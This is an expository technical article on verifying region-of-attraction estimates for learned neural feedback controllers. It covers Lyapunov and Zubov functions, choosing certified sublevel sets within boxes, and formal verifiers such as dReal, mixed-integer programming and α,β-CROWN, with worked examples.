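# Verifying region-of-attraction estimates for learned feedback controllers

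## Regions of attraction and learned Lyapunov functions

A feedback controller uses a machine's current state to choose the commands for its motors. Few controllers work from every starting state. For example, a drone that starts nearly level will settle into a hover, but one that starts upside down and spinning may not. The starting states from which the machine settles form its region of attraction. Researchers now often train a neural network as the controller, along with a second network, a Lyapunov function, which they hope to use to prove that a particular set of starting states lies inside the region of attraction.

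### The closed loop and its region of attraction

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that determines its future motion once the inputs are given. For a pendulum with a motor at the pivot, the state is the angle and the angular velocity, and the input u is the motor's torque. The laws of motion take the form x' = g(x, u), where x' is the rate of change of x. A feedback controller sets the input as a function of the state, u(x). Substituting this into the laws of motion gives the closed loop, x' = f(x). In discrete time, the controller acts at regular time steps, and the closed loop is x(t+1) = f(x(t)).

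An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop does not leave, so f(x) = 0 in continuous time and f(x) = x in discrete time. Authors usually shift the coordinates so that the target equilibrium is the origin. A learned controller does not automatically make the target an equilibrium. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, tested published controllers from an earlier method and found one with u(0) = 0.3733 for the double integrator, a mass pushed along a line (x1' = x2, x2' = u). This controller pushes a mass at rest on the target away from it, so the target is not an equilibrium and convergence to it cannot be proved. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the network's formula so that it gives the correct input at the target for any weights.

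The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target as time goes to infinity. A trajectory that starts in this region may move far from the target before converging. Applying the definition directly would mean following every trajectory for unlimited time.

### Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov's method replaces that impossible task with a condition that can be checked one state at a time. The idea comes from energy, which *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, illustrates using a pendulum with friction. The pendulum's energy E changes at the rate −b times the square of its angular velocity, where b is the friction coefficient. Energy therefore never rises, and the pendulum ends up at rest. This conclusion doesn't require a formula for the pendulum's motion.

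A Lyapunov function V generalises energy to systems that may have no useful physical energy. It must meet three conditions on the region of interest:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every x other than 0.
- V decreases along the motion at every x other than 0. In continuous time this means dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, where ∇V is the vector of slopes of V. In discrete time it means V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0.

The third, the decrease condition, causes nearly all the difficulty, because some network designs guarantee the other two. If it holds throughout a bounded sublevel set (all states where V is at most some level c), then trajectories that start in the set stay in it and converge.

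The continuous-time condition uses the derivatives of V, so Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, build V from the smooth function tanh. Networks made of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), have creases where the slope jumps, so the continuous-time condition requires a one-sided derivative. These networks suit discrete time, where the condition only compares two values of V.

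### An example by hand

Tedrake's notes use the one-dimensional system x' = −x + x³, which can stand for a closed loop. The right-hand side equals x(x² − 1), so the equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. Take V(x) = x² and apply the chain rule:

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − x²).

For 0 < |x| < 1, both x² and 1 − x² are positive, so dV/dt is negative. It is zero at ±1 and positive for |x| > 1. Every sublevel set x² ≤ c with c < 1 therefore lies in the region of attraction, and together these sets fill the interval (−1, 1).

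The true region of attraction is exactly (−1, 1). A state that starts at 1 or −1 stays there. For x > 1, the velocity x(x² − 1) is positive, so the state moves away from the origin, and by symmetry the same happens for x < −1.

Solving the system confirms this. Since V = x², the derivative above is dV/dt = −2V(1 − V), so V/(1 − V) decays in proportion to e^(−2t). If x starts at 0.9, this ratio falls from 0.81/0.19, about 4.26, to about 0.011 by t = 3, when x is about 0.10.

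With a step length of 0.1, the discrete-time version is x(t+1) = x + 0.1(−x + x³) = x(0.9 + 0.1x²). For 0 < |x| < 1, the factor 0.9 + 0.1x² lies between 0.9 and 1, so V = x² decreases at every step. From x = 0.5, the next state is 0.4625, and V drops from 0.25 to about 0.214.

### Why the controller and V are now networks

Guessing V = x² worked because the example has one dimension. A stable linear closed loop always has a quadratic V, which can be found by solving a matrix equation. For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares optimisation searches for a polynomial V such that V and −dV/dt are both sums of squares and so cannot be negative. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), notes that this method needs polynomial dynamics, scales poorly with dimension, and loses its convexity when the controller is also unknown.

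The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are also limited in shape. They are ellipsoids, as *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) points out, so if the region of attraction is not an ellipsoid, any ellipsoid inside it misses part of it. For some systems, no polynomial of any degree is a global Lyapunov function, even though every trajectory converges. One example on the plane is the system x1' = −x1 + x1x2, x2' = −x2, where x2 decays to zero and x1 then follows.

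Neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and their size grows more slowly with the number of state variables than the number of terms in a polynomial does. A neural controller has a similar advantage over the standard linear design, which starts from a linear approximation of the system at the target and is guaranteed to work only in the neighbourhood where that approximation is accurate. Training the controller and the Lyapunov function together appears to bring large gains. On the cartpole (a cart with a balanced pole, four state variables), Li and colleagues report a region of attraction more than 330 times the volume of the best earlier one.

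Chang and colleagues established the usual training method. Their loss, the Lyapunov risk, averages max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) over N sampled states and adds V(0)². Each term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. Gradient descent adjusts the controller and V to reduce the loss. A separate search then looks for states that still violate a condition and adds these counterexamples to the training data. Training and search repeat until the search finds no more counterexamples. Chang and colleagues search with a formal solver, so finding none proves that the conditions hold. Li and colleagues search with gradient steps, which take less computation but don't provide that proof. This method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), and variants of it are common in recent work, including *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) and *Learning and Verifying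 Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026).

### What a low training loss leaves open

The loss sums over a finite sample of the infinitely many states where the decrease condition must hold. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that a loss of zero therefore establishes the Lyapunov conditions only at the training samples. Between two samples, dV/dt can be positive without changing the loss.

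Tedrake is fairly comfortable with checking many samples, and notes that smoothness assumptions could extend the result to the states between them. Suppose the quantity under test changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within τ of a sample. Richards and colleagues state that a value below −Lτ at every sample then guarantees a negative value at every state. In the example above, on |x| ≤ 0.9, the derivative −2x² + 2x⁴ changes by at most about 2.23 per unit. With samples 0.1 apart, τ is 0.05, so the derivative must be below about −0.11 at every sample. The sample at x = 0.5 passes easily, with a value of −0.375. The sample at x = 0.1 has a value of −0.02 and fails, even though the derivative is negative there, because the derivative approaches zero near the equilibrium.

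A finer grid narrows the undecided patch but cannot remove it, and the number of grid points grows quickly with dimension. A spacing of 0.1 on [−2, 2] takes 41 points in one dimension and 41⁶, about 4.75 billion, in six.

Training loss can even be zero when the controller fails to bring some states to the origin. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate V(x) = x² + sin²(πx), which is positive away from the origin. Setting its slope to zero gives a local maximum at about P = 0.558 and a local minimum at about Q = 0.903. The paper's system is x' = u − x(x − P)(x − Q). Suppose training produces u = 0 for positive x. V then falls at every positive state except P and Q, where the motion stops and dV/dt = 0, so the penalty max(0, dV/dt) is zero at every positive state. But every trajectory that starts beyond P settles at Q instead of the origin. For example, a trajectory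 that starts at 0.6 moves outwards to 0.903.

Many authors require a decrease of at least some small ε, which makes the loss positive near such points. Zhong and colleagues found that this and similar remedies reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, and they instead propose a network whose slope vanishes only at the origin.

### Four sets and two questions

The phrase "region of attraction" is used for at least four different sets. For the system x' = −x + x³, these sets are distinct if we replace V = x² with the humped candidate V = x² + sin²(πx). The figures below are calculated from this example.

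| Set | What it depends on | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True region of attraction | The closed loop alone | −1 < x < 1 |
| Set where V decreases | The closed loop and V | Distance from 0 below 0.558 (0 itself excepted), or between 0.903 and 1 |
| Certified sublevel set | The closed loop, V, the level c and a proof | At best, distance from 0 below 0.347 |
| Set from which simulations converged | The closed loop, the starts tried, the run length and the tolerance | Of the starts tried, those at a distance below 0.829 |

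Every trajectory that starts inside (−1, 1) converges to the origin, but V rises along the hump as the state moves from 0.903 to 0.558. This shrinks the sublevel set more than the decrease set. V reaches 0.905 at x = 0.347, which is also its value at the bottom of the dip, so any higher level includes states next to the dip where V rises along trajectories. The certified set therefore covers about 35% of the true region. The last row assumes exact runs of length 5 and counts a run as converged if it ends within 0.01 of zero. A run from 0.9 also converges, but takes longer than that. Numerical error can also distort this set. Li and colleagues warn that too large a time step can make convergent trajectories look non-convergent.

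A trained V tends to fall between these extremes. SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a software tutorial, trains a small network on the same system and reports the interval (−0.788, 0.821), about 80% of the true region by length. The script finds this interval by evaluating V on a fine grid and keeping the states where V ≤ 1. It plots dV/dt but does not prove its sign between grid points, so the interval is an estimate, not a certified set.

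The set where V decreases can extend beyond the region of attraction. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) accepts only compact sublevel sets that lie inside the decrease set. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) studies a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. Its decrease set is larger than the sublevel sets inside the target domain, and the paper takes this as an indication that the true region of attraction exceeds the guaranteed one. That may well be true for the iron ball, but a larger decrease set does not imply it. For x' = −x + x³, take V = x²/(1 + x⁴). Its derivative along trajectories is −2x²(1 − x²)²(1 + x²)/(1 + x⁴)², which is negative everywhere except at 0 and ±1. V therefore decreases at x = 2, but the state starting there goes to infinity.

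Whether V satisfies its conditions and whether trajectories converge are separate questions. If V satisfies its conditions on a bounded sublevel set around a true equilibrium, all trajectories that start in that set converge to the equilibrium. A counterexample to the decrease condition rules out this particular V, but the controller may still work. A trajectory that truly fails to converge refutes any claimed region that contains its starting state.

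A system's trajectories can converge even when a candidate Lyapunov function fails the required conditions. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) show this in *Hyperlyve* with the two-variable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. All its trajectories converge, but their half-trained candidate, a ReLU network with eight units, violates the conditions in ten of the sixteen pieces into which it divides the plane. Li and colleagues found the same problem when they stopped training before the counterexample stage on two systems, the cartpole and a six-variable quadrotor. The success rate was 100% when they tested whether sampled trajectories converged, but 0% when they used a gradient search for violations of the decrease condition, and 0% under formal verification.

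## How a sublevel set becomes a certified region

The decrease condition requires only that V be about to fall at each state in some region, but certifying a set of starting states requires a claim about whole trajectories over unlimited time. Lyapunov's argument establishes that claim if the region is a compact (closed and bounded) sublevel set of V.

### From decrease to convergence

For a level c > 0, let S be the set of states where V ≤ c. Assume that S is compact, that dV/dt is continuous, and that dV/dt < 0 everywhere in S except at the origin.

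1. No trajectory leaves S. To leave, it would have to pass through a state where V = c. That state is not the origin, because V(0) = 0, so V is falling there. Just afterwards V is below c, and the trajectory is still in S.
2. V tends to zero. Along a trajectory V only falls, and it cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit a. Suppose a were positive. The trajectory would then stay forever among the states with a ≤ V ≤ c, a compact set without the origin. On such a set dV/dt has a largest value, which is some negative number −m. V would lose at least m per unit of time and would be negative after c/m units, which is impossible. So a = 0.
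3. The state tends to the origin. Pick any small radius r. Among the states of S at distance r or more from the origin, V has a smallest value, and it is positive. Once V has dropped below that value, the state is within r of the origin and stays there.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos reach the same conclusion with a standard theorem, LaSalle's invariance principle, in place of the second and third steps.

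For x' = −x + x³ with V = x² and c = 0.81, dV/dt = −2V(1 − V) is at most −0.0198 while V is between 0.01 and 0.81. V therefore falls from 0.81 to 0.01 in at most 0.8/0.0198 ≈ 40 units of time. The exact solution takes about 3, so the argument establishes convergence but greatly overestimates how long it takes.

In discrete time, the second and third steps carry over with V(f(x)) − V(x) in place of dV/dt. The first step changes because the state jumps and can leave S without passing through its edge. If V(f(x)) < V(x) ≤ c, the next state satisfies V ≤ c. This guarantees that it stays in S if S contains every state with V ≤ c, but not if S is only the part of the sublevel set inside some box. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require a stronger decrease, V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a fixed κ > 0, so V shrinks geometrically. With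 κ = 0.1, V is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps.

### Why the set where V decreases is not enough

Picture a plane with x1 running to the right and x2 running upwards, and the system

x1' = −x1 + x1³, x2' = −x2.

The vertical coordinate always decays. The horizontal one decays if |x1| < 1 and grows without limit if |x1| > 1. The region of attraction is therefore the infinite vertical strip between x1 = −1 and x1 = 1.

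The sublevel sets of V = x1² + x2² are discs. Its derivative, dV/dt = −2x1²(1 − x1²) − 2x2², is negative throughout the strip except at the origin. It is also negative outside the strip wherever |x2| > |x1|√(x1² − 1), because the decay of x2 outweighs the growth of x1 there.

The state (1.2, 2) meets this condition, with V = 5.44 and dV/dt of about −6.7. Along the trajectory from this state, V falls until time 0.27, when the state is near (1.45, 1.53) and V is about 4.43. V then rises, and x1 reaches infinity at time 0.59.

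The convergence proof does not apply to this starting state, because the disc through (1.2, 2) also contains states such as (1.5, 0), where V rises. The largest usable disc has radius 1. On the edge of the decrease set, V equals x1⁴, which is never below 1 there, so every disc with c < 1 fits inside the set.

### Choosing the level when the check covers a box

The region a formal verifier checks is usually a box. α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier for neural networks, takes only boxes as input, so *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) defines the certified set as the part of a sublevel set inside a chosen box.

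The box is generally not a region of attraction. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) verifies a pendulum controller for angles from 0 to 2π and angular velocities from −5 to 5, with the upright target at π. A pendulum at angle 2π with a positive velocity leaves this box at once, whatever the motor does. The paper therefore sets the level to the smallest value of V on the boundary of the box. In continuous time, a trajectory that starts in the box below that level cannot leave, because V would have to rise to that level first and V decreases along trajectories in the box.

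In discrete time, a state can jump over the boundary. Suppose the box is [−1, 1], V is 1 at both ends, and V dips to 0.4 at x = 1.3. A state at 0.8 with V = 0.7 may then jump to 1.3. V has fallen, as required, but the state is now outside the box, where nothing has been verified. Yang and colleagues therefore point out that the boundary minimum does not guarantee forward invariance.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli, following *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), close this gap by looking at V beyond the box. Let X be the verified box and let X_outer be a larger box that contains every state reachable from X in one step. The ring between them is the set of places where a state can land when it leaves. Their rule is

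c < c*, where c* is the minimum of V over the ring.

If x is in X with V(x) ≤ c, then V(f(x)) is below c*. V is at least c* everywhere in the ring, so f(x) must be in X. In the example with the dip, c* is at most 0.4, which excludes the start at 0.8. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) provides the same protection by defining V on all the successors as well and accepting only sublevel sets inside the checked region.

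The ring can be wide. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum benchmark, the training box extends to 12 in both angle and angular velocity, and one step lasts 0.05 s. From the corner (12, 12), the next angle is 12 + 0.05 × 12 = 12.6 for any torque, so the ring must be at least 0.6 wide. If we know only that the torque stays within its limit of 6 Nm, the angular velocity could jump from 12 to about 19.4, and the ring would have to be 7.4 wide. The extra width doesn't change the minimum of V over the ring if V grows outwards, because the minimum is then on the inner edge.

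Both the boundary rule and the ring rule stop the set from growing once it touches the box at a single point. Li and colleagues let it grow further in continuous time. Besides decrease inside the set, they require that at every state x where the sublevel set V ≤ c2 meets the boundary of the box,

f(x)·n(x) < 0,

where n(x) is the outward normal, an arrow perpendicular to the face and pointing out of the box. The flow must point inwards there. (At a corner, where two faces meet, the natural reading is that the condition holds for both.) Their proof considers the first moment at which a trajectory could leave. It cannot leave through the curve V = c2, because V is falling, and it cannot leave through a face, because the flow points inwards.

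The double integrator models a mass pushed along a line. On the right-hand face of the box, where position is largest, f·n is the velocity x2. The certified set may therefore touch that face only at states where the mass is moving left.

Yang and colleagues give the discrete-time counterpart, writing ρ for the level. For every state x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V drops by the fraction κ and f(x) is also in the box. States with V ≥ ρ pass automatically, so the verifier checks decrease only inside the set being certified. If the condition holds for one ρ, it holds for every smaller ρ, so they use bisection to find the largest level that passes.

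The strip example shows how much the choice of rule matters. In the box |x1| ≤ 0.9, |x2| ≤ 3, V = x1² + x2² decreases everywhere except at the origin. Its smallest value on the boundary is 0.81, at (±0.9, 0). In the discrete-time rows of the table, the controller acts in steps of 0.1 and κ is 0.03. Each step then brings both coordinates closer to zero, so no state leaves the box and the ring can be arbitrarily thin. The areas are calculated from this example.

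| Rule | Time | Largest certified set | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level below the minimum of V on the boundary | Continuous | Disc of radius just under 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Level below the minimum of V over the ring | Discrete | Disc of radius just under 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Flow points inwards where the set meets the box | Continuous | The whole box | 10.8 |
| Next state stays in the box | Discrete | The whole box | 10.8 |

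The newer rules also make training easier. Yang and colleagues tried to train a controller for a six-variable quadrotor under the older requirement that V decrease on the entire box, but a gradient search kept finding counterexamples. They obtained a controller that the verifier could certify when they required V to decrease only inside the sublevel set. A large box in six dimensions probably contains states from which no controller with limited thrust can recover, so there is little reason to expect V to decrease everywhere in the box.

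### Unbounded sets and second pieces

Compactness is easy to overlook because most V that people write by hand grow in all directions, but the previous section's V = x²/(1 + x⁴) does not. For x' = −x + x³ and the level 4/17, about 0.235, its sublevel set is the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 together with two unbounded pieces, x ≥ 2 and x ≤ −2. V decreases along trajectories in all three pieces, except at the origin, yet the two unbounded pieces lie outside the region of attraction. The third step of the proof fails here because V can be arbitrarily small far from the origin.

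Restricting the set to a box makes it bounded, but then only the part inside the box is certified. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's proposition defines the set as all states anywhere with V < c and concludes that it lies inside the verified box. This conclusion can be false if V drops below c again beyond the ring, because the set then has a second, unchecked piece there. Their expansion algorithm avoids the problem by returning only the states inside the box. Li and colleagues also state their theorem for the whole sublevel set, but their proof covers only its intersection with the box.

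A second piece of the sublevel set inside the box is harmless if V decreases at every state in it, because the convergence proof does not require the set to be connected. In continuous time, such a piece cannot exist under the rules above, because V would have a minimum on it and could not decrease from there.

The same danger arises when the check leaves out an inner region V ≤ c1, as most checks do. Consider x' = −x(x − 1)(x − 2), with stable equilibria at 0 and 2 and target 0. The function V = x²(x − 2)² + 0.01x² is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. V decreases at every state with 0.05 < V ≤ 0.9, so a check of that band passes. But the set V ≤ 0.05 has one piece around 0 and another around 2, and a trajectory from 1.5 converges to 2. The theorem of Li and colleagues still holds, since it guarantees only that trajectories enter V ≤ c1. Convergence to the neighbourhood of the target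 also requires V ≤ c1 to be a single piece around the target.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, rule this out by proving one more inequality, which shows that every state in the box with V ≤ c1 lies in a small ellipsoid around the target. They have already certified that ellipsoid with a quadratic Lyapunov function.

Another option is to build V so that its sublevel set cannot have a second piece. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) composes V from increasing functions along chosen directions, so that V rises along every straight line out from the origin. The sublevel set therefore contains the whole segment between the origin and any state in it. Two of the designs that Ledesma Martin and Pauli test, a convex network and the PLNet, also give connected sets, which a plain ReLU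 network does not guarantee. The PLNet sets V to half the squared length of G(x) − G(0), where G is an invertible network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's proposition holds as written for these designs, because a connected set that contains the origin and reaches past the ring would have to cross the ring, where V is too high.

### How the shape of V limits the set

Even with a perfect verifier and an unlimited box, V = x1² + x2² never certifies more than the unit disc of the infinite strip. Under the same dynamics, V = x1² + x2²/100 certifies an ellipse of the same width but ten times the height, and so ten times the area. The certified set is the largest sublevel set of V that fits, so Bechihi and Kapnopoulos choose V and the level together. Their loss counts the grid points x for which V decreases at every grid point with an equal or lower value of V, which directly approximates the size of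 the largest admissible sublevel set.

When a box limits the certified region, a rounder sublevel set can fill more of the box. A long, thin set touches the box early in its long direction and leaves most of it unused. In the PLNet, G stretches distances by a factor between μ and ν, so a smaller ratio ν/μ forces rounder sublevel sets. For the pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli fixed μ at 0.5 and found that lowering ν from 16 to 1 increased the certified area from 63.6 to 261.8, or from about 11% to 45% of the 24-by-24 training box. They used a single random seed, and the trend was less regular for their second system, a vehicle following a circular path. They also warn that the network may be unable to fit a valid V if the bounds are too tight.

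### Zubov's equation

The decrease condition is an inequality, and many functions satisfy it, including ones whose sublevel sets fill only a corner of the region of attraction. Zubov replaced the inequality with an equation whose solution has the true region as its natural limit. The unknown function, W, must be zero at the origin and strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in an open set A. It must approach 1 at the boundary of A, and it must satisfy

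∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is a function that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Zubov's theorem says that A is then exactly the region of attraction.

The role of the value 1 becomes clear from the way Liu and colleagues construct W. Choose a running cost ω(x), such as the squared distance from the origin, and let V(x) be the total cost along the trajectory from x over unlimited time. V falls at the rate ω, because the remaining cost shrinks as the trajectory uses it up. It is finite for states that converge and infinite for all others, and it grows without limit as x approaches the boundary of the region. No finite level of V therefore captures the whole region. The formula W = 1 − e^(−αV), with α > 0, squeezes the range from zero to infinity into the range from 0 to 1. By the chain rule,

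dW/dt = αe^(−αV) · dV/dt = −αω(1 − W),

which is Zubov's equation with Ψ = αω. The value 1 stands for infinite cost, and the region of attraction is the set where W < 1.

Liu and colleagues solve the equation by hand for x' = −x + x³. With ω = x², the total cost is V = −½ ln(1 − x²), and W = 1 − (1 − x²)^(α/2). For α = 2 this is W = x². The V in the first section was a solution of Zubov's equation, which is why its sublevel sets filled the entire interval (−1, 1).

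The same construction works for the strip. With ω = x1² + x2² and α = 2,

W = 1 − (1 − x1²)e^(−x2²).

At level 0.9, the sublevel set extends 0.95 to the left and right and 1.52 up and down. At 0.99, these distances grow to 0.995 and 2.15, and at 0.9999 the set extends more than 3 up and down. As the level approaches 1, the sets fill the infinite strip, which no disc could do.

For most systems nobody can solve the equation by hand, so a network learns W by minimising the mismatch between the two sides. Computing the total cost for training data would mean simulating every trajectory until it converges. Li and colleagues use a version with tanh in place of 1 − e^(−αV) and simulate only for a short time T, then add the cost up to T to the remaining cost the network predicts at the state reached. Even T = 0.01 s was useful. They also use the network's output to choose where to sample, drawing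 one batch of states from inside the current estimate and another from where the output is close to 1, near or beyond the boundary. On the cartpole the final region fills less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all uniform samples would fall outside it.

A learned W solves Zubov's equation only approximately, so the certificate still depends on checking the decrease condition. The highest level that passes the check measures how good the approximation is. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, Liu and colleagues verified the level 0.898, which covers 95.6% of the true region. For a stiffer version of the same oscillator, the verified level fell to 0.640 and coverage to 85.1%. For a model of two connected power generators, the figures were 0.742 and 82.5%. Zubov's equation gives full coverage in the limit, and these gaps come from the network's error and the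 need to keep the network small enough to verify.

### Growing the box during training

A fixed training box limits the size of the certified set. But if the box is too large, early training has to satisfy the decrease condition at states the controller cannot yet handle. Several methods therefore start with a small box and enlarge it. For the pendulum in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, the first box covered angles from 0.8π to 1.2π and velocities up to 1. Training on each new box started from the networks trained on the previous one, until the box covered angles from 0 to 2π and velocities up to 5.

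Wang and colleagues grow the sublevel set itself. They fit the largest cube inside it and adjust the weights to enlarge the cube, while limiting how much this weakens the decrease condition. The set may grow beyond the verification domain. In their pendulum example, the grown set had level 3.0, and they then reduced it to 2.3, where the set just touches the edge of the domain.

Yang and colleagues pick states they want to certify, because the volume of a sublevel set has no formula that training could maximise. Each of these states with V above ρ adds V/ρ − 1 to the loss, so training expands the set towards that state.

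Li and colleagues use simulated trajectories to set the size of the box. They periodically draw starting states from the current estimate, simulate them, and keep the runs that converge. The new box is the smallest one that contains every state those runs visited, enlarged by a constant factor. This leaves room for trajectories that swing outwards before they settle, which makes the inward-flow condition easier to meet. The box grew from ±1 in both variables to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in velocity for the double integrator, and from ±0.4 in all four variables to between ±3.6 and ±13.2 for the cartpole. The simulations determine only the training region, and the final box still has to pass the decrease and boundary checks.

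### Expanding the verified box ring by ring

After training, V may also decrease well outside the box on which the verifier checked it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use this to enlarge the verified box without retraining. They verify a thin ring just outside the box, add it to the box if it passes, and repeat with the next ring, without rechecking the inside. They stop at the first ring that fails or at a preset limit, then recompute c* using the landing ring around the enlarged box. The limit was 30 for the pendulum, up from 12, and 9 for path tracking, up from 3.

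The table gives the certified areas, averaged over five training runs.

| Form of V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Path tracking, before | Path tracking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network (L1 version) | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Plain ReLU network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

All sublevel sets of a quadratic V have the same shape, so if the box is the only limit, the certified area should grow with the square of the box size. The largest expanded areas reported in the quadratic rows match this prediction exactly: 60.451 × (30/12)² = 377.8 for the pendulum, where the box grew from 12 to 30, and 12.071 × (7/3)² = 65.7 for path tracking, where it grew from 3 to 7. In those runs, the original box limited the certified set, and the controller was already good enough for a much larger one.

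For path tracking, the quadratic V started with a smaller area than the PLNet but finished with more than twice the PLNet's area, because its decrease condition held much further outside the training box. A V that fits the training region best may therefore be a poor choice for expansion.

For the pendulum, an angle of 30 radians is nearly five full turns, and the controller treats angles that differ by a full turn as different states. So much of the added area consists of physical positions that the original box already contained, but with more turns to unwind.

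## Proving the decrease condition for every state

Training yields a function V and a band, c1 ≤ V ≤ c2, in which the decrease condition seems to hold. To prove that it does, a formal verifier must show that no state in the band has dV/dt ≥ 0, or V(f(x)) ≥ V(x) in discrete time. The band contains infinitely many states, so verifiers compute bounds that hold over whole regions. For example, if a calculation guarantees that dV/dt is at most −0.01 throughout a box, every state in that box satisfies the condition.

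The system x' = −x + x³ with V = x² shows how the methods differ. Its derivative is dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴. By symmetry, checking the band 0.04 ≤ V ≤ 0.81 only requires checking x from 0.2 to 0.9. The largest value of dV/dt there is −0.0768, at x = 0.2, so the decrease condition holds throughout the band.

### SMT solvers and their tolerance

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. Here the formula describes a violation of the decrease condition, so the condition is proved if the solver establishes that no such values exist. Chang et al. and Liu et al. both used dReal, an SMT solver that accepts functions such as sine and tanh.

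dReal works with intervals. For x between 0.2 and 0.9, −2x² is at most −0.08 and 2x⁴ is at most 1.3122, so their sum is at most 1.2322. This bound is far too high because it takes the first term at x = 0.2 and the second at x = 0.9. dReal discards any part of the box that cannot contain a solution, splits the rest and tries again. In this example, repeatedly halving the undecided intervals settles the question with five pieces. The last one, from 0.8125 to 0.9, passes with an upper bound of −0.008.

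No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind exactly, so dReal uses a tolerance δ, which the user chooses. It gives one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that no violation exists. This answer is exact, and it is a proof.
- "δ-sat" means that a solution exists once every inequality may miss by up to δ. There may be a real violation, or only a state where dV/dt is slightly below zero.

Suppose δ = 0.001 and the check extends down to x = 0.01. At x = 0.01, dV/dt is about −0.0002, so dReal may return "δ-sat" even though V decreases. A smaller δ can resolve this case but requires more splitting. For any δ, though, some states near the equilibrium fall within the tolerance, because dV/dt tends to zero there. Users therefore leave a neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the check.

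### Mixed-integer programming

If V, the controller and the dynamics consist only of linear steps and ReLU units, the discrete-time condition can be checked exactly by maximising V(f(x)) − V(x) over the region. The condition holds if the maximum is negative.

The ReLU units, y = max(0, z), are the only obstacle to ordinary linear programming. Suppose z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

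y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The solver chooses a, and either choice reproduces the ReLU exactly.

Each unit whose input could have either sign adds a two-way choice. Fifty such units give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Solvers eliminate most of them in groups, but *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still concludes that these encodings do not scale to large networks. It also points out that the method restricts which activation functions a controller may use.

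The dynamics are a further problem, since even a pendulum's equation contains a sine. One option is to train a ReLU network to imitate the dynamics, but the proof then applies only to the network. The solver OvertPoly instead bounds each nonlinear function above and below with piecewise linear functions. A proof that holds for everything between these bounds also applies to the original equations.

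### Linear bounds and a worked split

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that users of the verifier α,β-CROWN write the whole condition, including the dynamics, the controller and V, as one graph of elementary operations. The verifier bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions that are valid over the current box, whereas interval arithmetic uses constants. Combining these bounds gives a linear bound on the whole expression. A linear function is largest at a corner of the box, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner.

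On the interval from 0.2 to 0.9, the curve 2x⁴ bends upwards, so it lies below the chord between its endpoints:

2x⁴ ≤ 1.87x − 0.3708.

The curve −2x² bends downwards, so it lies below each of its tangents. The tangent at the midpoint, 0.55, gives

−2x² ≤ −2.2x + 0.605.

Adding the two gives dV/dt ≤ −0.33x + 0.2342. This bound is largest at x = 0.2, where it equals 0.168. It is much tighter than the interval bound of 1.2322 but still positive, so the check is inconclusive. The verifier splits the interval at 0.55 and repeats the calculation on each half.

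| Interval | Linear upper bound on dV/dt | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.330x + 0.234 | 0.168 | Undecided |
| 0.2 to 0.55 | −0.986x + 0.182 | −0.016 | Proved |
| 0.55 to 0.9 | 0.326x − 0.540 | −0.247 | Proved |

Splitting works because a smooth curve is closer to a straight line on a shorter interval. Two pieces are enough here, compared with five for plain intervals. This procedure is called branch and bound. A box that contains a violation can never pass, so verifiers also search the undecided boxes for counterexamples. If boxes remain undecided at the time limit, the result is inconclusive.

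The α in the verifier's name refers to slopes that it can adjust. Any tangent to −2x² gives a valid bound, and moving the point of contact from 0.55 to about 0.47 lowers the bound on the full interval from 0.168 to 0.066, although the interval must still be split. The verifier can also split on the sign of a neuron's input, and the β refers to multipliers that carry the information from such a split into the bounds. Graphics processors can do these calculations for tens of thousands of boxes at once.

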